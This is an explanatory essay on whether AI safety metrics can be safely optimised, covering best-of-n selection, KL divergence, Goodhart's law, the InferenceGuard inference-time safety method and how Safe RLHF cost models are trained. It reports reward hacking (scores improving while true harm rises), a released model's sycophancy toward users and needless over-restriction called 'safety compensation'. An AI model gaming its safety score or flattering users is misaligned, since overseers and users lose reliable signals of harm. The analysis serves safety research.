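# Defining AI safety metrics that can be safely optimised

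## The two promises inside the word "safe"

A safety metric is a computable score that people use to judge whether an AI system's output or action is safe. Some are rules written in a formal language. Others are classifiers, or cost models, which are neural networks trained on human judgements to score how harmful each response is. Developers rely on these scores because they usually cannot compute true harm, the damage the metric is meant to track, when a system produces an answer. They can optimise against a score by training a model to do well on it or by discarding answers that do badly. Whether this reduces the harm or only improves the score depends on the metric and on how strongly the developer optimises.

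Suppose a developer has proved that every response from its chat assistant will stay within a safety budget of 10, the highest total a response can score on the developer's cost model and still count as safe. A user asks whether she can take a cold remedy alongside her usual paracetamol, and the assistant says yes. The remedy also contains paracetamol, so she takes a double dose for a week, which damages her liver. The people whose judgements trained the cost model had marked down insults and help with crimes. The answer contained neither, so it scored 2, and the proof is still correct despite the harm.

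"Safe" here stood for two promises: that the output satisfies the metric, which the developer proved, and that the output is not harmful, which the user relied on. The developer's proof is a conditional guarantee: it shows that outputs satisfy a given safety metric, whatever that metric's relation to true harm. The answer about paracetamol is a case of missed harm, a harmful output that satisfies the metric. Conditional guarantees have been proved for real language models. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents such a proof for a system called InferenceGuard, and "safe" in the title means that a response's accumulated cost stays within a budget.

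### Steering a model without retraining it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over answers, and the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next.

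Developers can shift this distribution by retraining the model. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also leave the weights fixed and intervene at inference time, when the model generates an answer, by ranking, discarding or redirecting drafts. Ji and colleagues favour this second approach because retraining is expensive and prone to overfitting, and a separate module adapts quickly to a new metric.

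The simplest method of this kind is best-of-n. The system draws n answers independently from the unmodified model, called the reference model, scores each one, and returns the answer with the highest score, or the lowest if the score is a cost. This works well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, best-of-64 outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning, and even best-of-4 significantly boosted human preferences. However, the method requires more computation for every answer. In Ji and colleagues' tests on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, a single answer from the model alone took 1.1 seconds, while best-of-500 took 145 seconds.

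As n grows, the returned answers drift away from what the reference model would ordinarily write. KL divergence measures the drift. Write P(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and Q(y) for the probability that the steered system returns it. Then

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) · log [ Q(y) / P(y) ],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. In words: for each answer the steered system might return, work out how many times likelier the steering has made it, take the logarithm, and average over what the system actually returns. The result is zero if steering changes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a system simply keeps drawing until an answer passes some test, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so a test that half of all answers pass costs 0.69 nats and a test that one in a hundred pass costs 4.6.

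Researchers long quoted the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence for best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. They give an example in which a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 4, it returns the better answer 15 times in 16, and the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula is close when a model spreads its probability over a great many answers, each very unlikely, and n is not too large.

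Retraining involves the same trade-off between score and drift. Beirami and colleagues write the common aim of most alignment methods as maximising the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets how heavily drift is penalised. A smaller β puts more pressure on the score, as does a larger n in best-of-n. Developers like to keep the divergence small because a small divergence suggests that the model has kept its abilities. The divergence measures how much selection has taken place, and the formula has no term for harm.

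### Proxies and Goodhart's law

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) distinguishes the proxy reward, the computable signal that a method optimises, from the true reward, the output quality that the signal stands for. A safety metric stands for true harm in the same way, but with the sign reversed because harm is something to reduce.

The two can diverge at more than one point. OpenAI trains reward models, networks that predict human preferences, because having people check every answer for accuracy or helpfulness costs too much. These predictions can be wrong, and OpenAI concedes that even human preferences may fail to measure what we care about, though it sets that problem aside to focus on the mathematics. A reward model's accuracy is a step further removed from what we care about, and *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, calls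 it "a proxy for a proxy".

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates it with banks. If a regulator requires capital reserves of 3 per cent, defined in some exact way, accountants will rearrange balance sheets to meet the definition, and the ratio will become a much weaker sign of whether a bank is stable. Later writers have sorted such effects into four kinds by their mechanism. The law is a useful proverb, but it doesn't specify how far a measure can be optimised before it fails, or whether some measures would never fail.

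### Three questions about a metric

Someone who hears that a system is safe according to a metric can ask:

1. Does the output satisfy the metric?
2. Does the metric track true harm on ordinary outputs, the ones the reference model writes when nobody is selecting?
3. Does it still track true harm on outputs that someone has selected with its help?

A conditional guarantee establishes only that the output satisfies the metric. This is useful, since most systems offer no proof of anything. Kim, Thonet and colleagues study what they call guaranteed generation. Their ideal is the distribution that stays closest to the original model while always satisfying a stated constraint, and they argue that training alone cannot reach it. But the definition works the same way for any constraint, even a ban on the letter e.

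The paracetamol answer was an ordinary output, and the metric failed to track harm on it. Something similar happened in practice in 2025, when OpenAI released a model that flattered its users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. According to RLHF Book, expert testers had flagged before release that the model "felt off", but no evaluation in the deployment process tracked sycophancy. A model can pass every test in such a process and still be sycophantic, however rigorously its developers show that it passed.

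Tracking harm on selected outputs is a further demand, and a metric can meet the ordinary standard and fail this one. Suppose that for some request, 1 per cent of the answers that pass the metric are harmful. An auditor who samples passing answers at random finds about 99 in 100 harmless and might reasonably sign the metric off. The developer, however, also wants helpful answers, so the system draws n passing answers and returns the one with the highest helpfulness score. Suppose too that the harmful answers score highest on helpfulness. This is not far-fetched if the request is for something dangerous and the harmful answers are the ones that comply in full. The system then returns a harmful answer whenever the draw contains at least one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

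| Passing answers drawn (n) | Chance that the returned answer is harmful | Returned answer satisfies the metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | always |
| 10 | 9.6% | always |
| 100 | 63% | always |
| 500 | 99.3% | always |

The guarantee holds in every row. The result depends on the assumption that the harmful answers look the most helpful. If helpfulness were unrelated to harm, the share of harmful answers would stay at 1 per cent for every n, and if harmful answers looked unhelpful, it would fall as n increased. The auditor's random sample estimates the 1 per cent but does not show which of these cases applies.

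KL divergence would not have revealed the problem either. Best-of-100 moves at most 3.6 nats from the distribution of passing answers. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically move around 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to move that far. An amount of selection that ruins one metric can therefore leave another usable.

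Engineers have long had names for part of this. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) separates verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" for showing that a system meets its specification, "validation" for checking that the specification meets the needs of users or society, and "validity" for how well a measurement tool measures what it claims to. A conditional guarantee is verification in this sense, and the paracetamol case is a failure of validity. The Singapore Consensus glossary has no separate entry for a measure that was valid until somebody began selecting with it, which is unfortunate because this is the case an ordinary validity check is most likely to miss.

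### What "safely optimised" means

A metric can be safely optimised if optimising harder for it, or for another goal constrained by it, does not increase true harm. The definition has two halves because developers use metrics in two ways. They can optimise the metric directly, by having a system return the candidate with the safest score, or use it as a constraint, by having the system return the most helpful candidate whose score is within a set limit. The example in the table is of the second kind, and nobody in it was trying to exploit the metric.

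Let θ be the pressure applied (for example, the n in best-of-n) and H(θ) the average true harm of the resulting outputs. The requirement is that H(θ₂) ≤ H(θ₁) whenever θ₂ > θ₁, over the range of pressures anyone will use. In the table, H rises from the start, so the metric fails at n = 2. Because H is an average, many small improvements can also lower it even if a rare disaster becomes more likely. A developer who fears that disaster should use its probability instead of the average.

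Even a fairly inaccurate metric may meet the definition. Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with an example involving two jointly normal, positively correlated quantities, only one of which is observable. Picking the case with the highest observed value is still the best way to get a high hidden value, although the hidden value will be less extreme. A safety metric that consisted of true harm plus unrelated, well-behaved noise would be of this type, and choosing the lowest score would lower harm on average at every n. The essay *Constructing Goodhart* calls it "surprisingly non-trivial" to build a model in which optimising a nearly correct measure does worse than not optimising at all. Yet the metric in the table fails at once, even though it was right about 99 passing answers in 100. Whether a metric meets the definition depends on where its errors lie relative to what the system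 is selecting for.

When the requirement fails and optimisation keeps or improves the metric's value while true harm rises, the result is metric hacking, or reward hacking if the metric is a reward. Khalaf and colleagues define the inference-time version by a threshold of optimisation pressure beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. They call this rise and fall in true reward "inevitable" in their abstract for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, but their theorem establishes less. Under its conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so it may improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. Steady improvement meets the definition of safe optimisation at any pressure, but improvement followed by decline meets it only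 up to the threshold, so a claim that a metric can be safely optimised means little unless it specifies a range of pressure.

Checking such a claim requires values of H, but nobody can readily compute true harm. Researchers get round this by working in an artificial setting where the true value can be computed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels the data used to train a proxy, and the researchers track the gold score while they optimise the proxy. Because the gold score is the true reward by stipulation, the experiments can measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model under optimisation, but they cannot test whether the gold scores were right in the first place.

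## How a guarantee at inference time is built

True harm is difficult to compute, so InferenceGuard's proof covers only a score. Ji and colleagues published it with a working implementation, so readers can compare the proof's requirements with what the software does.

The method treats writing an answer as a constrained Markov decision process. In this standard model from reinforcement learning, an agent moves from state to state by taking actions, each action has a cost, and certain costs must stay below a limit. "Markov" means that what can happen next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is choosing the next token. The transition involves no chance, because the chosen token is added to the end of the text.

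Every answer has a task cost and a safety cost. The task cost is the negative of a helpfulness reward and is assigned once, when the answer ends. The safety cost comes from the cost model, which also scores unfinished text, so an answer can use up its safety budget long before the last token. Ji and colleagues write this budget as d and set it to 10 in their experiments. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less, except at γ = 1, where all costs count in full.

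Because costs add up over the text, a fixed budget also allows less cost per token in longer answers. A budget of 10 over 128 tokens allows an average of about 0.08 per token. A long answer that scores slightly badly throughout can exceed the budget, while a short answer with a single vicious remark costing 9 passes.

### A limit on the average or on every answer

The textbook form of the problem limits the average. Among all policies (rules for choosing the next token), find the one that solves

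minimise E[ Σ γᵗ · task cost ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ · safety cost ] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over everything the policy might write. Suppose that half the answers cost 2 and the other half cost 18. The average is 10, so the policy satisfies the constraint, and half of its answers cost nearly twice the budget.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a version of this problem "safety compensation". A model trained under an average constraint can satisfy it by being needlessly restrictive on some prompts, which offsets unsafe responses to others. The paper's method retrains the model with a constraint on every prompt and penalises each prompt's violations separately. The paper claims better safety across "nearly all prompts", which is much weaker than a guarantee.

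A limit on each prompt's average would still let milder answers to a prompt offset worse ones, but a user receives only one answer and gets no benefit from the milder ones the model might have given. Ji and colleagues therefore remove the expectation from the constraint and require the accumulated cost of each response to stay within d almost surely, meaning with probability one. Since the vocabulary is finite and answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible answers, so the policy can never produce one that exceeds d.

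The Lagrangian method, the usual tool for constrained problems, is a poor fit for this stricter demand. It multiplies the safety cost by a weight λ, adds the result to the task cost, and minimises the sum. Ji and colleagues object that λ needs tuning and that such methods generally have to compute gradients through the language model, which they want to avoid. The weighted penalty also doesn't enforce a limit, because a high enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose λ is 1, the safety budget is 10, and the task cost is the negative of the reward. An answer with reward 6 and safety cost 9 has a sum of 3, while an answer with reward 20 and safety cost 11 has a sum of −9. The method picks the second answer, even though it exceeds the budget.

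### Counting down the budget

InferenceGuard instead carries a running count of the budget that remains. The idea comes from Sauté RL, a method that Sootla and colleagues published in 2022 for reinforcement learning in general; Haitham Bou Ammar is an author of both papers. The tracker z starts at d and changes with every step:

z(t+1) = (z(t) − cost(t)) / γ.

With a budget of 10, γ = 1 and successive costs of 2, 3 and 6, the tracker falls to 8, then 5, then −1. The budget runs out at the third step, and a penalty applies.

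Dividing by γ adjusts the remaining budget for the discount. At γ = 0.9, the same three costs reduce the tracker to about 8.9, 6.5 and 0.6, and no penalty applies because the discounted total, 2 + 2.7 + 4.86 = 9.56, is within the budget. Heavy discounting would thus allow an answer to incur more cost if the cost came later, which is odd for a safety rule. Ji and colleagues use γ = 0.999, so a cost at the 128th token counts about 12 per cent less than the same cost at the first.

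The policy incurs the ordinary task cost while z is above zero, and an infinite cost once z reaches zero or less. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, because a policy that minimises its expected cost will avoid exhausting the budget if it can. Standard methods then apply, in particular the Bellman equation, which calculates a state's value from the cost of the best next action and the value of the state that action leads to.

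In Sauté RL's original setting, the tracker supplies missing information, because a robot's position doesn't reveal how much damage it did on the way there. For a language model, the text so far already determines how much of the budget has been used. The tracker therefore adds no information in principle, but it saves other parts of the system from computing this themselves.

### What the theorem requires

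Ji and colleagues prove that if the problem with the infinite penalty has an optimal policy with a finite expected cost, that policy keeps every response within the budget almost surely, and no other policy that does so has a lower expected task cost. The policy stays within the budget because an over-budget answer has infinite cost. Any positive probability of writing one would make the policy's expected cost infinite, which contradicts the assumption that it is finite.

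The argument works for any safety cost, which the revised abstract makes clearer than the original did. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) retitled the work *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time* for Transactions on Machine Learning Research. They now write that the method "aims to" generate safe responses almost surely and that the formal guarantee holds with respect to the given cost model. The guarantee also depends on further conditions, which concern whether outputs satisfy the cost model in the first place.

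**Safety costs must not be negative.** Ji and colleagues consider this natural, since a violation normally incurs a penalty. The accumulated cost can then never fall, so an answer that ends within budget was within budget at every step. However, the cost model in their experiments does produce negative scores. Answers from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, average −2.89 before any steering.

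If the tracker uses negative scores unchanged, a bland opening can offset a high-cost passage later in the answer. With a budget of 10 and γ = 1, costs of −8 and 17 take the tracker to 18 and then to 1. No penalty applies, although the second passage alone would have exhausted the budget. The theorem's bound on the total still holds, because a tracker that stays above zero implies a total below 10, but such a total no longer means that each part of the answer was tolerable. The claim of optimality fails because the penalty now also rules out answers whose running total briefly exceeds the budget and then falls back below it. Clipping negative scores to zero would restore the condition that costs are never negative. Ji and colleagues do not explain in the first version whether they clip, though their remark that the tracker only decreases over time assumes this condition.

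**The model's internal state must reproduce costs and transitions.** To save computation, InferenceGuard evaluates partial answers using the language model's hidden or latent state, which is the set of numbers the model computes internally as it reads the text. The theory assumes that the cost computed from this state equals the cost computed from the text, and that the state evolves with the same probabilities as the text. The assumption about transitions is close to how these models already run, because the software stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens and computes the next state from those results and the new token. The assumption about costs is stronger, because the cost model is a separate network and any distinction it draws between two texts must be recoverable from the language model's state. Ji and colleagues build this equality into a definition, and cite earlier work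 on language models as dynamical systems for the view that the state contains enough information.

The theorem applies only if some policy has a finite cost, meaning that there is a way to answer within the budget. If a polite refusal scores low, this condition holds for nearly any prompt.

**The penalty must be large enough.** This is the easiest of the conditions to meet. Software replaces the infinite penalty with a large number n, which could matter for a robot in an unpredictable world. If n is 1,000 and a shortcut goes wrong once in 100,000 attempts, the risk adds only 0.01 to the expected cost, and the optimal policy may well take the shortcut. Text generation has no such accidents, because a chosen token always has the same effect. If an over-budget answer costs n instead of its task cost, the exact optimum avoids it whenever n exceeds the task cost of the best answer within budget.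 Ji and colleagues prove more generally that the optimal values rise with n and converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem.

The proof also needs the task cost to be bounded and non-negative and to meet some technical continuity conditions. The task cost in the experiments is a reward of around 7 with its sign reversed, so the theorem applies as written only after adding a constant to make the cost non-negative.

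### The search that replaces the optimal policy

Finding the theorem's optimal policy exactly would mean comparing every possible answer, so InferenceGuard uses beam search, which extends many drafts in parallel and discards the weaker ones along the way. In the published settings, it draws 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the unmodified model, scores them, keeps the best quarter, and extends those by another 32 tokens, repeating until the answers are complete.

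The score of a complete answer is its task cost if the tracker is above zero, and the penalty n otherwise. To score an unfinished draft, the system can query the cost model as it goes, use a critic, or do both. The critic is a network of about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of the language models in the experiments, and it takes the hidden state and the tracker as inputs. It estimates whether the answer will finish within the budget and what the final task cost will be. If the first estimate is above 0.5, the draft's score is the predicted task cost, and otherwise it is the penalty.

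Ji and colleagues sampled five answers from the base model for each training prompt, scored them, and trained the critic to predict the outcome from the partial text. The critic therefore estimates what happens when the unmodified model continues the text, whereas the Bellman equation in the theorem describes what happens when the optimal policy continues it. The two can differ a lot. Suppose 40 per cent of the unmodified model's continuations from some draft would stay within budget. An accurate critic would score the draft below 0.5 and the draft would be penalised, even though a search that drew 128 continuations would be virtually certain to find one within budget. This underestimate probably makes the answers somewhat less helpful and does little damage to safety. Ordinary prediction errors can make the critic's estimates either too high or too low.

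If every candidate in a round fails, InferenceGuard tries again and steers away from tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed candidates. The published settings allow two rounds. After the second, the algorithm in the paper's first version keeps the candidates even if none passed. InferenceGuard can therefore return an answer that its own cost model scores as over budget.

How often this happens depends on how rare acceptable continuations are. If we treat the two rounds as 256 independent draws, ignoring the steering away from failed tokens, the search has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one acceptable continuation when one in 100 is acceptable, and a 23 per cent chance when one in 1,000 is. The theorem requires only that an acceptable answer exists, but the search also depends on the reference model generating one reasonably often.

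An easy repair would be for the software to check the finished answer against the cost model and return a fixed refusal if the answer exceeds the budget. As long as the refusal scores within budget for that prompt, every output would satisfy the metric, and the proof would not need a decision process or Bellman equation. The more elaborate theorem also guarantees that the optimal policy sacrifices no more helpfulness than the budget requires, but the implementation only approximates that policy.

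### What the experiments measured

Ji and colleagues tested the system on PKU-SafeRLHF, a benchmark whose prompts include requests for help with cyberattacks and counterfeiting, with 37,400 training samples and 3,400 test samples. They applied it to Beaver-7B-v3 and to Alpaca-7B, which had no such safety training. For comparison they adapted several existing methods, giving some of them a price on safety cost and others the tracker. These are some of the results for Alpaca-7B:

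| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Answers within budget | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.47% | 1.1 |
| Best-of-500 with a price (λ = 5) | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.17% | 145 |
| Best-of-500 with the tracker | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.74% | 145 |
| Beam search with the tracker, 128 drafts | 8.29 | 0.64 | 58.89% | 39 |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 7.08 | −0.63 | 88.14% | 65 |
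| InferenceGuard with the critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.04% | 71 |

InferenceGuard raised the share of Beaver-7B-v3's answers that were within budget from 75.89 per cent to 99.7 per cent without the critic, and to 100 per cent with it.

A low average cost can hide many answers that exceed the budget. In the table, best-of-500 with a price has the lowest average cost of the six rows, lower even than InferenceGuard with the critic, yet nearly half of its answers exceed the budget. Replacing the price with the tracker raises the average cost but puts more answers within the budget. Ji and colleagues observe that the priced methods are too cautious on answers that were already safe, which seems much like safety compensation. The methods all used λ = 5, and nobody claims it was the best choice, so this is a fairly weak test of what pricing can do. Still, doubling λ in best-of-500 raised the share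 of answers within budget to only 54.01 per cent and cut the average reward to 5.51.

The cost column lists an average of 1.33 for the unmodified model, although about 70 per cent of that model's answers have a cost above 10. If both figures describe the same quantity, the remaining answers must average about −19 or lower, and negative scores play a large part in the results. The column may instead record something other than the accumulated cost. Ji and colleagues' description leaves this open, which is one more reason to find out how the tracker treats scores below zero.

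Most of InferenceGuard's advantage seems to come from the retries, the part of the system with the least theory behind it. With 128 drafts each, beam search with the tracker gets 58.89 per cent of answers within budget, and InferenceGuard without the critic gets 88.14 per cent. According to Ji and colleagues, plain beam search falls short because it doesn't account for previous mistakes. The second round and the steering away from failed tokens address this. The critic then adds about three percentage points.

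A method can also score well on safety cost while producing useless answers. ARGS, which steers token by token, kept 81.6 per cent of Alpaca's answers within budget when Ji and colleagues had it follow the cost model alone, but its average reward was 0.19. Its answer to a question about attacking a financial institution includes the words "conclusions have been learned yet to my current knowledge to date". A budget on harmfulness does not rule out text like this, because the text is harmless. InferenceGuard's use of a task cost keeps its answers readable.

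The proof gives a guarantee with probability one, but the implementation kept only 91.04 per cent of answers within the budget on Alpaca-7B, about nine percentage points short. If each of the 3,400 test prompts counted once, some 300 answers exceeded the budget. Beaver-7B-v3 had no failures on the 3,400 prompts. If those prompts were a random sample, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,100 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and the rate could be higher on other kinds of prompts. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, to future work.

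The safety rate also cannot detect harm that the cost model misses, because the same model supplied training targets for the critic, guided the search and decided which answers counted as safe. If it wrongly scores an answer as harmless, the search favours that answer and the evaluation counts it as a success. The experiment therefore measures how often the search found an answer that the cost model accepts. A cost model's errors come largely from how its developers trained it, and heavy selection can make them more frequent among the returned answers. A separate judge with different errors would have caught some of them, but Ji and colleagues report no safety rate from one in the first version.

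### What other guarantees take as given

Other methods from 2026 start from different assumptions and prove different things. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) addresses the need to tune the price λ by hand. Its method, LARA, estimates λ from a small calibration set and combines the reward and the λ-weighted cost into a single score, which existing inference-time methods can then use. For best-of-n, the calibrated λ corresponds to the solution of the expected-cost problem. LARA takes the reward and cost scores as given and relies on calibration prompts that resemble future ones. It controls only the average cost, so low-cost answers can offset high-cost ones. For methods that steer token by token, the paper describes LARA as a heuristic without an exact guarantee. *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (Tan, Dong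 and colleagues, 2026) also accumulates risk over a whole answer, but does so to prevent one suspicious token from triggering a refusal. It supports the method with experiments on jailbreak attacks and harmless prompts.

Steering can miss harmful answers, but it also often changes answers that would have been safe anyway. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) try to bound how often this second error happens. They assume every complete answer has a label r, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and define the value V of a partial answer as the probability that the unmodified model, continuing from there, ends with r = 1. Their filter forbids any token that would take V below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of all other tokens unchanged.

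If V is exact, the filtered model is safe at least as often as the original, and from every point it reaches, its chance of finishing safely is at least c. The filter can run out of options only at the first token. After that, the current V is always at least c, and since it is the average of the values that the possible next tokens would give, at least one of those values must also be at least c.

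The bound on needless intervention uses the same averaging property. Among answers that end safely, V rarely makes a deep dip along the way, and a standard result on fair games, Ville's inequality, limits how rarely. If the unmodified model answers every prompt safely with probability p, at most a share

[ c / (1 − c) ] · [ (1 − p) / p ]

of its safe answers ever crosses the threshold. With p = 0.8 and c = 0.1, that is 2.8 per cent. At c = 0.5 it is 25 per cent. At c = 0.99 the formula gives a number far above 1 and so no information at all. A developer who wants near-certain safety from this filter has to give up the assurance that it will mostly leave good answers alone.

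InferenceGuard's critic applies a very similar test to blocks of text instead of single tokens, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. Both systems replace an exact quantity with a learned estimate. Einbinder and colleagues point out that an estimate of V need not have the averaging property, so the bound can fail. They recover control of the error rate with conformal calibration, which sets the threshold using held-out answers known to be safe. They also show that the learned filter behaves exactly like the ideal one if no estimate is off by more than 0.1 and no token's true value lies within 0.1 of the threshold. The common alternative, which multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with V, has no margin within which errors are harmless. With a steering strength of 10, errors of up to 0.1 can shift as much as 46 per cent of the probability to the wrong tokens.

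All of this concerns errors in predicting r. If r is 1 for a harmful answer, even an exact V steers the model towards that answer.

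## How harm becomes a number

Before developers can steer a model by a safety score, they need a way to produce one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe how they turned human judgements into a cost model, in enough detail to show where they had to make choices that no data could settle. Researchers still build on this work. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the *Safe RLHF* constraint on harmfulness and extends it to every version of the model that runs during training. The *Safe RLHF* project also produced Beaver-7B-v3, one of the two models in the InferenceGuard experiments.

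### The people behind the labels

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, began with prompts likely to provoke harmful answers and had a language model write three to six answers to each. Paid annotators first checked each question-and-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled it "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a thorough answer can rank above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

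The categories come from a sister project, *BeaverTails* (2023). Ji, Liu and colleagues (a different Ji from the one behind InferenceGuard) concede that the list may not cover every type of harm. It has no category for bad medical advice, and the nearest is misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. An annotator who knew that the cold remedy contained paracetamol might have used that category for the answer that damaged the user's liver, but anyone else would have seen a polite and plausible reply.

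Annotators never find out what the user did with an answer, so their labels record how risky the text looks to a reader rather than the harm it caused. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that safety depends on users and contexts as well as systems, since the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone do damage. A developer could score consequences instead by following up with users, but this would be slow and intrusive, and for the worst harms the data would arrive too late. Scoring text is therefore usually the practical choice.

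The developer also has to decide whose judgement counts. The annotation firm tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answer key at least 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the labels. These checks weed out honest disagreement along with careless work. One of the 14 categories is "Controversial topics, politics", and a candidate could fail the test by disagreeing with the researchers about it. BeaverTails acknowledges that its annotators had similar cultural backgrounds, which may have narrowed the range of views in the data.

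This matters most for borderline cases. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts, chosen partly because people were likely to disagree about them. Models predicted the ratings significantly better when they accounted for who was rating, which suggests that much of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people rather than carelessness. The wording of the question also matters. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, annotators gave higher scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. Women gave higher scores than men on both.

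One response is to keep the disagreement in the data. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) stores safety votes as distributions across demographic groups instead of reducing them to one label, which shows how far apart the groups are. But a system that optimises a score needs a single number for each answer, so somebody must still make a value judgement about whether to use the average, the majority view or the view of the most worried group.

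### What the score's sign means

Dai and colleagues built the cost model from LLaMA-7B, an open language model, by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, C. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, write h for the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful and l for the other. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(C(h) − C(l)) − log σ(s(h) · C(h)) − log σ(s(l) · C(l)),

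averaged over all pairs. Here s is +1 if annotators labelled the answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability.

The first term uses the comparison. It follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that h ranks as more harmful depends only on the difference between the two scores. The other two terms use the labels to push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. If the model gives a set of criminal instructions a score of 2 and a refusal a score of −1, the comparison term is 0.05, the label terms are 0.13 and 0.31, and the loss is 0.49. The labels are needed because a comparison shows only which answer is worse, not whether either is acceptable. Adding 100 to both scores would leave the comparison term at 0.05 but raise the refusal's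 label term to 99.

Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the score of an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, so σ(C) is roughly the probability that annotators would call an answer harmful. A score of 0 means 50 per cent, a score of 2 means 88 per cent, and a score of 10 means 99.995 per cent. A high score therefore reflects confidence that an answer is harmful more than how much harm it does. The comparisons add some information about degree, because the worse of two harmful answers should score higher. But rankings have no units, so a score of 4 does not mean twice as much harm as a score of 2.

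On test data, the sign of the first round's cost model score agreed with the annotators for 95.62 per cent of answers. In the second and third rounds, agreement fell to about 85 per cent. The later cases were probably harder, because the answers came from models that had already trained against earlier cost models, and researchers had added prompts that still drew harmful answers from those models.

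The cost models were less accurate at ordering pairs, getting 74 to 76 per cent right in the three rounds, where guessing would get 50 per cent. But the annotators often disagreed. Dai and colleagues report 66.53 per cent agreement on safety. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, annotators agreed 81.68 per cent of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91 per cent on which of two answers was less harmful.

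This disagreement limits how accurate any model can appear. Suppose each annotator gives the consensus answer with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 66.53 per cent when p is about 0.79. Even a model that always predicted the consensus would match a single annotator only 79 per cent of the time, so 74 per cent may be close to the highest achievable accuracy. A larger network could remove only a small part of the remaining error, because most of it comes from disagreement between people.

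The score was still useful. Three rounds of training, each with fresh labels, reduced the share of answers to the evaluation prompts that annotators judged harmful from 53.08 per cent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 per cent for Beaver-7B-v3. These judgements did not rely on the cost model, but they did come from the project's own annotators.

### The threshold and the total

Dai and colleagues initially wanted every answer to score 0 or less. They found this difficult with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. An answer that scores −3 has about a 5 per cent chance of being labelled harmful. No measurement could show that −3 is a better limit than −2, because the choice depends on how much helpfulness a developer would give up to avoid one more harmful answer.

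A developer must also decide how to add up harms, including across categories. BeaverTails tested replacing the learned cost with 14 separate classifiers, one per category. Training on the average of their outputs produced a model that GPT-4 judged more harmless than Alpaca-7B in 59.07 per cent of comparisons. Using the highest output raised this to 64.50 per cent, while the learned cost reached 82.57 per cent. BeaverTails notes that an answer flagged in several categories need not be worse than one flagged in a single category. Averaging also dilutes a grave harm in one category when the other 13 scores are low.

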